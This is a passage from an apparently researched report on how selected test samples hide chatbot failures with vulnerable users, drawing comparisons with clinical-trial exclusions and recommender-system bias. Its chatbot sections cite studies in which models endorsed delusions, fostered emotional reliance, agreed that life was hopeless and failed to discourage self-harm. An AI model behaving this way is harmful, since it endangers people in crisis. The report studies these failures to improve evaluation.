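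Choosing cases this way also flatters the next model. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the original failures were probably bad luck and would disappear in any retest. OpenAI also trains its models with the same written guides that it uses to define a good reply. The other evidence it published, in its post on sensitive conversations, suggests a real but smaller improvement:

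| Area | Failures on the hard test, August to October | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real use | Reduction from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% to 7% | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 49% to 2% | 95% | About 80% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |

The clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others. But the first two rows show larger gains on the tests than in real use, as one would expect if the choice of test cases exaggerated the improvement. For suicide and self-harm, where OpenAI already had tests, the gains on the tests and in real use are close.

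### Do newer models still fail?

Later studies have found large improvements in some models and serious failures in others. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real chat histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm. GPT-4o showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, in about 50% of its replies, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. But progress was uneven. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32%), and Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a relationship with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

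Failures were also more common in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The two tests covered different conversations and used different standards, so both results could be right. A ten-exchange audit such as SIM-VAIL would miss most of this effect.

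SIM-VAIL also tested the underlying models without the personas and instructions that companies add to their products. In mid-2026, Liao, Lim and colleagues tested the products themselves for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026). They ran 960 conversations with simulated users who were thinking about or planning suicide, and counted harmful behaviours such as agreeing that life was hopeless.

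| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

If these results are right, the products that attract people looking for company are also among the least safe for someone in crisis. The worked example at the start of the report assumed that a vulnerable person faced the same risk in the test and in the product. Companion apps would have a higher harm rate among vulnerable users and probably a larger share of such users, and these two factors multiply.

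Recognising a crisis wasn't enough to make a chatbot safe. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them. The companion apps often responded without judgement but seldom referred the user to help. A test that measured only empathy or recognition of risk would have missed many of these failures.

The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking. GPT-5.4 was the only judge, and six experts reviewed the definitions in the scoring guide but not the scores. Even Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of conversations, which could reflect real mistakes or an overly strict judge. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) also found safety failures in long conversations with simulated vulnerable users, with profiles based on psychotherapy case reports.

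### Which failures were absent, diluted or invisible?

These studies give strong evidence that a test can omit vulnerable users' problems or its scorer can miss them. The evidence for dilution comes mostly from arithmetic.

| Evidence | Absent | Diluted | Invisible to the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | People aged 18 to 24, among those surveyed | Self-harm was one of the less common topics | Not tested |
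| Kempermann and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested directly | Yes, though the size is uncertain |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | Testing only healthy users would miss many failures | Avoided by design | Likely for scorers who see only one reply |
| OpenAI | Psychosis, mania and emotional reliance, until October 2025 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Moore and colleagues | Short tests leave out the effects of long conversations | Avoided by design | Not tested |
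| Liao and colleagues | Tests of the underlying model leave out the product's persona | Avoided by design | Likely for scorers who check only recognition or empathy |

OpenAI's testing left out a kind of conversation, though not necessarily a kind of person. Hiring more varied testers would have helped only if they had thought to raise the subject. Writing the missing test was quicker, but someone first had to notice the gap.

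An overall average can hide low scores for vulnerable users if they make up a small share of a test. In Kempermann and colleagues' study, when the judge had the client's profile, it gave GPT-5's financial advice an average of 5.76 for clients with low vulnerability and 3.22 for those with high vulnerability. If 99% of a test's users were in the first group and 1% in the second, the overall average would be 5.73, higher than the 5.04 the judge gave the same advice without profiles. A developer could give the judge everything it needed to know about each user, publish only the average, and make the advice look safer than it did without profiles.

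## What do clinical trials show about results from selected samples?

Doctors also rely on averages from one group to treat another. A company tests a new antidepressant on volunteers who meet certain entry criteria, and doctors then prescribe it to patients who often don't. Because these criteria are published, researchers can count the patients who would not have qualified and check whether they fare differently.

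### Why trials exclude people

Some exclusions protect the participants. A trial of a drug that can upset the balance of salts in the blood will leave out people whose kidneys are failing, and a trial that uses a dummy pill may leave out people at serious risk of suicide, because it would be hard to justify giving them one. Other exclusions make the result easier to interpret. If many participants drink heavily, take other medicines or give up halfway, it is harder to tell what the drug did. *Opioid substitution and antagonist therapy trials exclude the common addiction patient* (Dennis, Roshanov and colleagues, 2015) explains that trials for opioid addiction often leave out people with other psychiatric disorders, partly because researchers expect them to follow the treatment less reliably.

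A study has *internal validity* to the extent that the treatment caused the measured difference. It has *external validity* to the extent that the result holds for people outside the study. Strict entry criteria usually increase internal validity but reduce external validity. Random assignment doesn't remove this conflict, because it makes the treated and untreated participants alike without making them resemble other patients. According to *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues, 2015), "pragmatic" trials, which admit a wider range of people and treat them more as an ordinary clinic would, can provide some of the missing evidence about other patients.

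### How many patients do the criteria exclude?

Researchers in Rhode Island applied the psychiatric entry criteria of 158 placebo-controlled antidepressant trials to 1,271 outpatients with major depression. The average trial would have excluded 86.1% of them, and the strictest would have excluded 99.8%. The criteria have also become stricter. Trials published between 1995 and 2009 would have excluded an average of 83.8% of the patients, and those published between 2010 and 2014 would have excluded an average of 91.4% (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026, *Equiflow*).

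Clinical trials often exclude people because of suicide risk or substance use. Van der Lem, de Wever and colleagues found in *The generalizability of psychotherapy efficacy trials in major depressive disorder* (2012) that 17 of 20 psychotherapy trials excluded people with alcohol or drug problems and eight excluded people with suicidal thoughts. All 13 trials in *Sexual dysfunction associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in adults with depression*, a review of a common type of antidepressant, excluded people at active risk of suicide and people with a recent substance problem.

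Opioid addiction trials often exclude the typical patient. Dennis and colleagues found that 36 of 60 trials had excluded people with another psychiatric disorder. That rule alone would disqualify 74.4% of the 394 patients they studied at Canadian methadone clinics.

Kennedy-Martin and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that compared trial samples with ordinary patients in cardiology, mental health and cancer care. In 37 of them (71.2%), the researchers concluded that the samples were unrepresentative or that the differences might limit how far the results applied. This percentage does not measure how often trial results turned out to be wrong. In mental health, estimates of the share of patients who would not qualify for a trial ranged from 33% to 98%.

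Researchers can also exclude people from a dataset without meaning to. Ellen and colleagues describe a hypothetical team studying heart strain in intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The team starts with a real database of 126,750 patients and narrows it to 17,161. It then keeps only the 1,094 who had a particular blood test. This last step raises the average age from 64.6 to 69.1 and cuts the Hispanic share from 3.9% to 1.0%, although the team didn't intend to select by age or ethnicity.

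### Do excluded patients have worse outcomes?

Results usually differ between patients who would have qualified for a typical trial and patients who would not, but the size of the gap varies widely. The table compares the two groups.

| Patients | Share who would not qualify | Outcome | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, Finland | 79.9% | In hospital with psychosis within a year | 17.2% | 18.4% |
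| Schizophrenia, Sweden | 78.3% | In hospital with psychosis within a year | 14.8% | 20.1% |
| Depression, United States | 77.8% | Remission | 34.4% | 24.7% |

The first two rows come from *Representation and Outcomes of Individuals With Schizophrenia Seen in Everyday Practice* (Taipale, Schneider-Thoma and colleagues, 2022), which used the national patient registers of Finland and Sweden. All 25,259 patients had been stable on an antipsychotic for 12 weeks. After adjusting for length of follow-up, the researchers estimated that ineligible patients had a 14% higher risk of a hospital stay for psychosis in Finland and a 47% higher risk in Sweden.

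Those averages combine groups with very different risks. Finnish patients who had attempted suicide had a 61% higher risk than eligible patients, and Swedish patients who had done so had more than double the risk. But Finnish patients whom a trial would exclude for their age, nearly all of them over 65, had a 29% lower risk than eligible ones. A researcher who looked only at the Finnish average would think the exclusions made little difference.

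The share of patients excluded is also a poor guide to how much their outcomes differ. Taipale (2026) reports in a conference abstract, *Mind the gap*, that typical criteria would exclude 79% of people with schizophrenia and only about 34% of those with major depression, yet the gap in outcomes was considerably larger in depression. These shares depended heavily on which physical illnesses counted as grounds for exclusion, which may partly explain why her figure for depression is so far below the 86.1% from Rhode Island.

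The American row comes from STAR*D, a large government-funded study that enrolled people who had come to a clinic for treatment and barred advertising for volunteers. Everyone began with the antidepressant citalopram. Of the 2,855 patients in the comparison, 635 would have qualified for a typical trial. Those 635 were younger, better educated and more often employed than the rest, and fewer had attempted suicide. Two of them (0.3%) had a psychiatric hospital stay, compared with 56 of the other 2,220 (2.5%). A trial limited to patients like those 635 would have had very few hospital stays to learn from.

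Other researchers dispute the study's remission rates. *Restoring STAR\*D* criticises the original publications for departing from the protocol, mainly by using a measure of remission chosen after the fact, and reports much lower rates on reanalysis. The gap between the two groups is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because both groups filled in the same questionnaire.

The main evidence against a large effect of patient selection comes from van der Lem and colleagues, who tested common exclusion criteria on 598 Dutch outpatients with depression. Past or present alcohol and drug problems did not significantly affect how much patients improved. Patients whose depression was severe enough for them to enter a trial improved by about seven points more on a 60-point scale than those with milder depression. But all the criteria together explained only 2% to 11% of the variation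 in outcomes, and the researchers concluded that the criteria were not a major threat to the trials' relevance.

This is fair for the typical patient but is weak evidence about rare ones. Only 14 of the 598 patients had a drug problem and 30 an alcohol problem. Even with these two groups combined, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations. They did not test suicidal thoughts, because too few of the 20 trials had used them as a criterion. More than half of the clinic's depressed patients had no follow-up assessment, although they had looked similar to the others at the start.

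The share of variation explained is also a misleading measure of danger to a small group. For a trait that people either have or don't have:

share of variation explained = p × (1 − p) × d²

Here p is the share of patients with the trait and d is the gap in outcome, in standard deviations. Even if the 2.3% of patients with drug problems had done one standard deviation worse than everyone else, which is a very large gap, drug problems would have explained only about 2% of the variation in outcomes.

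### A worse outlook or a different effect?

None of these comparisons shows that the treatments worked less well for the excluded patients. People with long illnesses and past suicide attempts would probably do worse on any treatment, or on none. A worse prognosis differs from effect modification, in which a treatment has a larger effect in one group than in another.

Suppose that 34% of eligible patients and 25% of excluded patients recover on a drug. Whether the drug helps the excluded patients less depends on how many would have recovered without it (invented figures):

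| | Eligible patients | Excluded patients |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with the drug | 34% | 25% |
| Scenario A: would recover anyway | 24% | 15% |
| Benefit in scenario A | 10 points | 10 points |
| Scenario B: would recover anyway | 24% | 23% |
| Benefit in scenario B | 10 points | 2 points |

In scenario A, the trial correctly estimates the benefit for everyone despite its narrow sample. In scenario B, it overstates the benefit for excluded patients by a factor of five. Neither STAR*D nor the Nordic study can distinguish the two, because every STAR*D patient took citalopram and every Nordic patient was taking an antipsychotic when follow-up began. The ineligible Nordic patients were no more likely than the eligible ones to stop their medicine, which is weak evidence that it suited them about as well. A proper test would enroll both eligible and ineligible patients, randomly assign the treatment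 within each group, and report the results separately.

Prognosis can still affect the amount of harm. If a drug doubles everyone's risk of some complication, it adds one percentage point for a person whose risk was 1% and 20 points for a person whose risk was 20%. The relative effect is the same, but a trial that enrolled only people at 1% risk would not show how many complications to expect among people at 20% risk.

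### Spironolactone in Ontario and Tayside

Spironolactone is a drug that makes the body shed salt but keep potassium. Too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalaemia) can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill. The danger is greater for people with weak kidneys and for those who also take ACE inhibitors, a standard treatment for heart failure.

The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) tested spironolactone on 1,663 people with severe heart failure. *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (1999) reports that 46% of the placebo group died during the trial, compared with 35% of those on spironolactone, and that the organisers stopped it early because the benefit was clear. Serious hyperkalaemia (high blood potassium) was rare, and *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports it in 10 patients on placebo and 14 on the drug.

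The trial had excluded people whose blood already contained too much potassium or creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Staff then tested participants' blood every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year and every six months after that, according to *14.1 Heart Failure*, part of Pfizer's label for the drug.

Doctors in Ontario took up the drug quickly. *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004) followed older patients who were taking ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital with heart failure:

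| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions for spironolactone | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions with hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths linked to hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

In 2001 alone, Ontario had an estimated 560 more of these admissions and 73 more hospital deaths (range 27 to 120) than earlier trends predicted. Another change in those years could have caused the rise, but it was abrupt and followed the trial's publication, and doctors already knew that the drug could cause hyperkalaemia.

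Ontario saw no significant fall in deaths from all causes, but this is weaker evidence against the drug than it looks, because its use rose by only 11.5 percentage points. Even if the drug had saved 11 lives per 100 users, as in the trial, there would have been only about one fewer death per 100 of these patients, a difference that is easy to miss.

Ko, Juurlink and colleagues found in *Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients* (2006) that the Ontario patients averaged 75 years of age, compared with 65 in the RALES trial, and that half were women, compared with 27% in the trial. Of the 1,502 patients who left hospital with a prescription for spironolactone, 18% had had high potassium during their stay and 23% were also taking potassium supplements. Only 8% of patients had creatinine above the trial's limit, but about 70% had moderate or worse kidney disease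 on a fuller estimate of kidney function, so a doctor who relied on the trial's creatinine limit would have missed most of the patients with this degree of kidney disease.

Evidence from Tayside in Scotland complicates the conclusion that the wrong patients got the drug. Spironolactone use among comparable heart-failure patients rose even further there, from about 20 to 70 per 100 between early 1999 and late 2001. In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010) found no increase in hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia, and the rate of serious hyperkalaemia in outpatient blood tests fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100.

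The number of potassium tests in Tayside roughly doubled over the same period. Mild hyperkalaemia became more common, which the researchers take as a sign that doctors were catching the problem early. Of 578 patients who developed serious hyperkalaemia on the drug, 78% stopped taking it. Tom MacDonald, the study's senior author, credited low doses as well as monitoring in the University of Dundee's *Study offers reassurance on commonly prescribed drug* (2010).

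Tayside is one region with about 400,000 patients and only a handful of such admissions at any time, so its results carry less weight than Ontario's. Still, they make it likely that Ontario's deaths had two causes: the patients were frailer than those in the trial, and many probably went without the blood tests that had kept the trial's participants safe. A better-matched trial sample would have addressed only the difference in frailty.

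### Carrying a result to another population

Statisticians can sometimes correct for the difference in patients. They combine the trial's participants with a sample from the population they care about, then give each participant a weight equal to the odds that someone with the same characteristics (x) comes from that population and not from the trial:

weight(x) = P(target population | x) ÷ P(trial | x)

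Suppose that a trial of some drug had admitted a few people with weak kidneys, and that the drug causes a complication in 1% of people with healthy kidneys and 10% of those with weak ones. These figures are invented:

| Kidneys | Trial participants | Sample of patients | Weight | Complication rate | Participants after weighting | Complications after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 900 | 500 | 0.56 | 1% | 500 | 5 |
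| Weak | 100 | 500 | 5 | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 1.9% | 1,000 | 55 (5.5%) |

The trial's unweighted average is 1.9%, but the weighted average is 5.5%, which is correct for the patients. To estimate a treatment's effect, researchers weight the treated and untreated groups in the same way and subtract one weighted average from the other.

The correction makes the result less precise, because much of it now depends on 100 people. The weighted trial provides about as much information as an unweighted one with 360 participants. If only 10 people in the trial had weak kidneys, each would count 50 times, and one extra complication among them would raise the estimate by five percentage points. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) therefore advises researchers to look for people whose estimated chance of joining the trial is close to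 zero. In a worked case in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024), 8% of the target population had extreme weights and a further 2% could not have entered the trial, for example because they were minors or pregnant.

The method cannot account for people who could not have entered the trial. If nobody in the trial has weak kidneys, the weight for people with weak kidneys would be 500 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The calculation can then use only the healthy participants, so it gives 1% instead of 5.5%.

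Researchers must then either limit the question to the people the trial covered or extrapolate from a statistical model. *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019) describes the first option as the most common response. Extrapolation works only if the pattern continues outside the range of the data. For example, a drug that is safe down to a certain level of kidney function may suddenly become unsafe below it.

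*Transportability without positivity* proposes using the trial for the people it covers and a simulation based on outside knowledge for the rest. In the example, earlier research on the drug might suggest that between 2% and 15% of people with weak kidneys will have the complication. The average for all patients would then lie between 1.5% and 8%. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting 1%, and it shows that researchers need to study people with weak kidneys next.

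*Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data* (2024) points out that broad clinical records are likely to include patients like those in a trial, while a trial with strict entry criteria often has nobody like some of the patients in the records. This makes it easier to use outside data to learn more about a trial's participants than to use the trial to learn about everyone else.

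Reweighting can also fail when researchers did not record the characteristic that matters. Suppose the trial in the table had recorded age but not kidney function. Half its participants were over 70, compared with 80% of patients, and weak kidneys were more common among the older participants (15%) than the younger ones (5%). Weighting by age would raise the estimated complication rate only from 1.9% to 2.2%, which is still too low because patients are much more likely to have weak kidneys than participants of the same age.

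This failure is harder to notice than a missing group. The weights, 1.6 for older participants and 0.4 for younger ones, look reasonable, and the adjusted sample matches the patients on everything the researchers measured. Only someone who suspected that kidneys mattered would know that the answer was still wrong.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

The statistics of selected trial samples apply directly to chatbot annotators. OpenAI screened its early annotators and Anthropic protected its red-teamers for much the same reasons that trials exclude patients, to get cleaner measurements and to keep people safe. Reweighting also has the same limits, so a developer can't weight annotators by loneliness if nobody asked them about it. Because trials had mixed results on outcomes, an unrepresentative pool of annotators is a reason to check for effect modification but doesn't prove it.

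The 158 antidepressant trials published their eligibility criteria, so anyone can apply them to a clinic's patients and see whom the trials would have excluded. Because AI companies disclose little about how they choose annotators, outsiders can't calculate an equivalent of the 86.1% figure.

A drug also has an indication, a stated condition that it treats. Because spironolactone has one, *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* could report that about 31% of American prescriptions for it after RALES went to patients outside the trial's criteria. A general-purpose chatbot has no such condition, and someone who asks it about a spreadsheet and later about a divorce is using it as intended both times. It also has no defined dose. Participants in RALES took 25 milligrams of spironolactone a day, while one person may talk to a chatbot for five minutes and another for eight hours.

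Most chatbots also reach people without a prescriber. In Tayside, someone ordered the blood test, read the result and could lower the dose. A person who becomes more isolated while using a companion app usually has no one to do this kind of monitoring unless the developer does. The developer also earns money from continued use, which would be a serious conflict of interest for a doctor.

A chatbot can change substantially within two months, while spironolactone is still the same drug that American regulators approved in 1960. ChatGPT's score on OpenAI's psychosis and mania test, for example, more than tripled in seven weeks. RALES, a trial of spironolactone, followed patients for an average of two years. If a chatbot trial took that long, the version it tested would probably no longer exist by the end, but its findings about which users are most at risk might stay valid for longer.

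Chatbot developers do have far more data on use, and they can examine conversations on the day they happen. The Ontario findings appeared almost five years after the trial that prompted the prescriptions. But the Ontario researchers could link each prescription to hospital records. A chat log ends when the user stops typing, so developers can't tell from it whether the user feels better or is in hospital.

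## What do recommender systems show about learning from self-selected users?

A recommender system picks which songs, films, posts or products to show each person. It learns from a log of what people have watched, clicked, bought or rated, so all its data come from people who chose to use the service and chose what to respond to. Researchers studied what such logs leave out long before ChatGPT existed.

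The log is like a grid with a row for each user and a column for each song. A few cells contain a rating and the rest are empty. The system finds patterns in the ratings it has, predicts the missing ones and recommends the songs with the highest predicted ratings. To test it, developers usually hide some of the known ratings and check how well the system predicts them. Both training and testing depend on the assumption that ratings are "missing at random", which roughly means that a person's opinion of a song doesn't affect whether its rating is missing.

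### Chosen songs and random songs

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested this with 2006 data from LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Participants rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and the researchers compared these ratings with the ones the same people had given in ordinary use. The study had 35,786 participants, and the main analysis covers 5,400 who had already rated at least ten songs in ordinary use.

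Ratings of four and five stars were many times more common in the log than among the random songs. Listeners hadn't simply become harsher for the study, because when someone had rated the same song both times, the two ratings mostly agreed. Marlin and colleagues used 400 of the listeners to estimate how likely the log was to contain each kind of rating:

| Rating the listener would give | Chance that the log contains it |
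|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

If a listener would give one star to 400 songs and five stars to 100, the log would contain about 6 of the one-star ratings and 23 of the five-star ones. About 80% of these logged ratings would be five stars, compared with 20% if the listener rated all 500 songs.

About 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. But 78% said they rated songs they hated "very often", which is hard to reconcile with a 1.4% chance that they rated such a song. They probably seldom heard those songs, because they could steer their stations towards music they liked. A log can therefore lack bad ratings even when users are willing to give them.

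The researchers then trained two models on logged ratings and tested them on the random songs. The first model, which ignored selection, was wrong by 1.21 stars on average, and the second, which used the chances in the table, was wrong by 0.71. Making the first model more complex improved its fit to the log but slightly worsened its predictions for random songs, so a developer who looked only at the log would have mistaken the more complex model for a better one. When the second model had to learn the chances from the log, with only a rough guide to their values, it still beat the first, but its error was well above 0.71.

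The study chose songs at random, but its participants had all clicked on a link in the player, and the main analysis left out listeners who rarely rate anything. It corrected for people choosing which songs to rate, but not for differences between people who rate songs and people who don't. Those differences are closer to the problem with chatbots.

### Correcting the log

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) compare recommending a film to giving a patient a drug in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They weight each rating by one divided by its chance of appearing in the log, much as researchers reweight the participants in a trial. Positivity must hold here too, meaning that every user must have some chance of rating every item.

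They also showed that a log can make the worse of two systems look better. They filled in the gaps in a real set of film ratings, so that they had a "true" answer for every film, and then hid about 95% of the answers in a realistic pattern. Two sets of predictions were correct except for some films that they wrongly predicted would get five stars:

| Mistake | True average error | Error measured from the log | Error after weighting |
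|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 5 stars for films worth 1 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicts 5 stars for films worth 4 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The first system makes far worse mistakes, but they involve films that people rarely rate, so few of them appear in the log. A chatbot evaluation can rank two models wrongly for the same reason, if one model's worst failures happen to people who are rarely included in the test.

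On the Yahoo songs, the correction cut the average squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. It helped less in a simulated online shop, where 290 paid workers each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The error there fell from 1.202 to 1.093, or 9%. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the chances for the songs from a small random sample of ratings, and for the coats from recorded characteristics such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour. That may explain some of the difference, although selection could also have been weaker among the coats.

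### Frequent users count for more

Companies often run A/B tests, in which a random half of the people who turn up are given a change and compared with the other half. The comparison is fair, but the people who turn up are not a random sample of users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users, half of whom visit every day while the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users.

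If p is a person's chance of visiting on a given day, then:

chance of appearing in a test of k days = 1 − (1 − p)^k

After a week, more than 99% of the lighter users in the example would have appeared. But longer tests can still miss people who visit very rarely. Someone who opens a product one day in 30 on average has only a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test. In Wang and colleagues' model, doubling the length of a test only halves the bias.

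The bias was modest in their simulation of a 14-day test. The usual estimate exceeded the true effect of 0.333 by 0.022, or about 7%. A correction based on leaving out each day in turn removed nearly all of the bias. But the correction assumes that the change being tested doesn't affect how often people visit, which probably wouldn't hold for a companion chatbot's new reminder or voice. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) points out that timing matters too, because a weekend test includes too many people who don't work at weekends.

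This bias could cause vulnerable users to be either overrepresented or underrepresented in the test. An isolated person who talks to a chatbot every night is almost certain to be included, but someone who uses it only in a rare crisis will probably be missing.

Frequent users also supply much of the training data, and their tastes may be unusual. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) divides users into four groups of similar size, based on their activity and the popularity of the items they like. The group of very active users with niche tastes accounted for 38.5% to 44.5% of all interactions.

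*User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) found in three Amazon datasets that a small group of active users got significantly better recommendations than everyone else. A survey of the field, *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022), concludes from a similar comparison that active users dominate the models. That conclusion may be too strong, because a system has more information about someone who has rated 500 products than about someone who has rated five. It would give the first person better recommendations even if both had the same influence on its training.

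### Harmful exposure in a small group

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, tracked the YouTube use of 1,181 American adults from July to December 2020. Participants came from a survey panel and installed a browser extension that recorded what they watched and what YouTube recommended. The team oversampled frequent users and people with high racial or gender resentment, then weighted the sample to resemble the adult population.

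The team studied two kinds of YouTube channel. "Alternative" channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and extremist channels include those of white supremacists. 15% of participants watched any alternative video and 6% watched any extremist one. 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative videos, and 0.6% for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. Among people who had watched at least one alternative or extremist video, the mean time on alternative videos was 26 minutes a week, but the median was 1.1 minutes. The heaviest viewers of alternative channels spent a median of 29 hours a week on YouTube, compared with 12 minutes for all participants.

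In this sample, 0.6% is about seven people, so replacing a few volunteers could have changed the result. Viewing of mainstream news was also concentrated, with 3.8% of participants accounting for 80% of views, so concentration alone isn't a sign of harm. The podcaster Joe Rogan's channel, which many people would not consider harmful, made up 22% of the time spent on alternative channels.

Most of the evidence suggests that the audience selected itself. Participants' self-reported hostile sexism in 2018 strongly predicted their viewing in 2020. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of such channels. Only 3% of participants followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without already subscribing to one of that kind. But Chen and colleagues make no causal claims. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, and its older system may have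 helped form the attitudes people reported in 2018. The extension also didn't record viewing on phones.

Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025; full story in the Deccan Chronicle) describes an internal document in which Meta reported a similar, though less extreme, pattern among teenagers on Instagram. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year, and its researchers then manually reviewed a sample of what those teenagers had seen over three months.

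| Share of what they saw | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Material related to eating disorders or body image | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All sensitive material | 27% | 13.6% |

If every teenager saw the same number of posts, the first kind of material would make up 4.7% of what the whole group saw. That is less than half its share of what the 223 teenagers saw, and they would account for 43% of all exposure to it.

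Meta's screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive material because Meta built them to find posts that break its rules, and most of these posts didn't. This is a large-scale example of harm that the scorer doesn't detect. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) reports that user surveys often suggest more harm than platforms' own figures, which generally count only clear violations.

Meta's researchers said they couldn't establish cause and effect, since teenagers who already felt bad might look for this material. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok, addresses part of this problem by using test accounts, which have no feelings of their own. Accounts that engaged with mental health videos saw potentially harmful material in 22.5% of the videos, about twice the rate for accounts that avoided the subject. That difference comes from how the accounts behaved and how TikTok responded.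 A platform can therefore turn an existing interest into heavier exposure, whatever caused the interest.

Platforms can also reduce exposure to toxic posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment that did this on a social media platform. Exposure fell by the largest percentage among the people who had previously seen the most toxic posts.

### Who leaves and who stays

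So far the users have been a fixed group, but people also leave products that serve them badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a system on whoever remains:

group's users next period = group's users now × share who stay + new arrivals

A system that minimises its average error gains most by serving the majority well. The minority gets worse results, so more of them leave. The next round of data contains fewer of them, and the retrained system serves them worse still. In one simulation, this happened even though two groups began at the same size and the system was similarly accurate for both, with high accuracy. Chance fluctuations left one group with slightly less data, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from that group.

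Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of tweets in African-American and standard American English. They had 1,000 paid workers retype tweets in one of the dialects, rate their satisfaction and say whether they would keep using the system. The researchers then simulated how the two groups would grow or shrink. One training method gave extra weight to the largest errors and used no record of who belonged to which group. It raised median satisfaction in the minority group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, but served the majority slightly worse.

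But nobody in the study actually quit, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed. The method also can't easily distinguish a neglected minority from faulty data or a deliberate attack, because all three produce large errors.

The same arithmetic works in reverse if vulnerable people stay longer than others. In *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024), each group settles at a size equal to its new arrivals divided by the share who leave in each period. The table applies this to a product where 10% of new users are vulnerable and 90% of the other users stay each month (invented figures):

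| Vulnerable users who stay each month | Vulnerable share of users in the long run |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 18% |
| 98% | 36% |

If vulnerable users stayed at the 95% rate and each sent three times as many messages as other users, they would make up a tenth of new users but send 40% of the messages.

Whether people keep using a system that serves them badly depends largely on whether the bad result feels bad to them. People can tell when autocomplete keeps suggesting the wrong word, and may give up on it, but someone whose chatbot agrees with a delusion may be delighted and come back the next day. The year-long follow-up of Character.AI users doesn't settle whether leaving or returning is more common when chatbots serve people badly.

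The remedy also depends on why people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that equalising errors between groups keeps each group's share of users stable if people leave because of errors, but not necessarily if they leave for another reason. A developer who tracks only whether people leave will miss harmful replies that users find pleasant.

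The users who stay can also be unrepresentative of their own group. In a simulation in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), one group fell to 8.9% of users although it was not under-represented at the start. In both groups, the most interested users stayed, so the log contained less and less information about everyone else.

### Engagement and what is good for people

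Even a perfectly representative log records what people did, which may differ from what they want or what is good for them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models people as having two sets of preferences, one for their real goals and one that governs what they click on in the moment. A system that learns only from clicks will serve the in-the-moment preferences.

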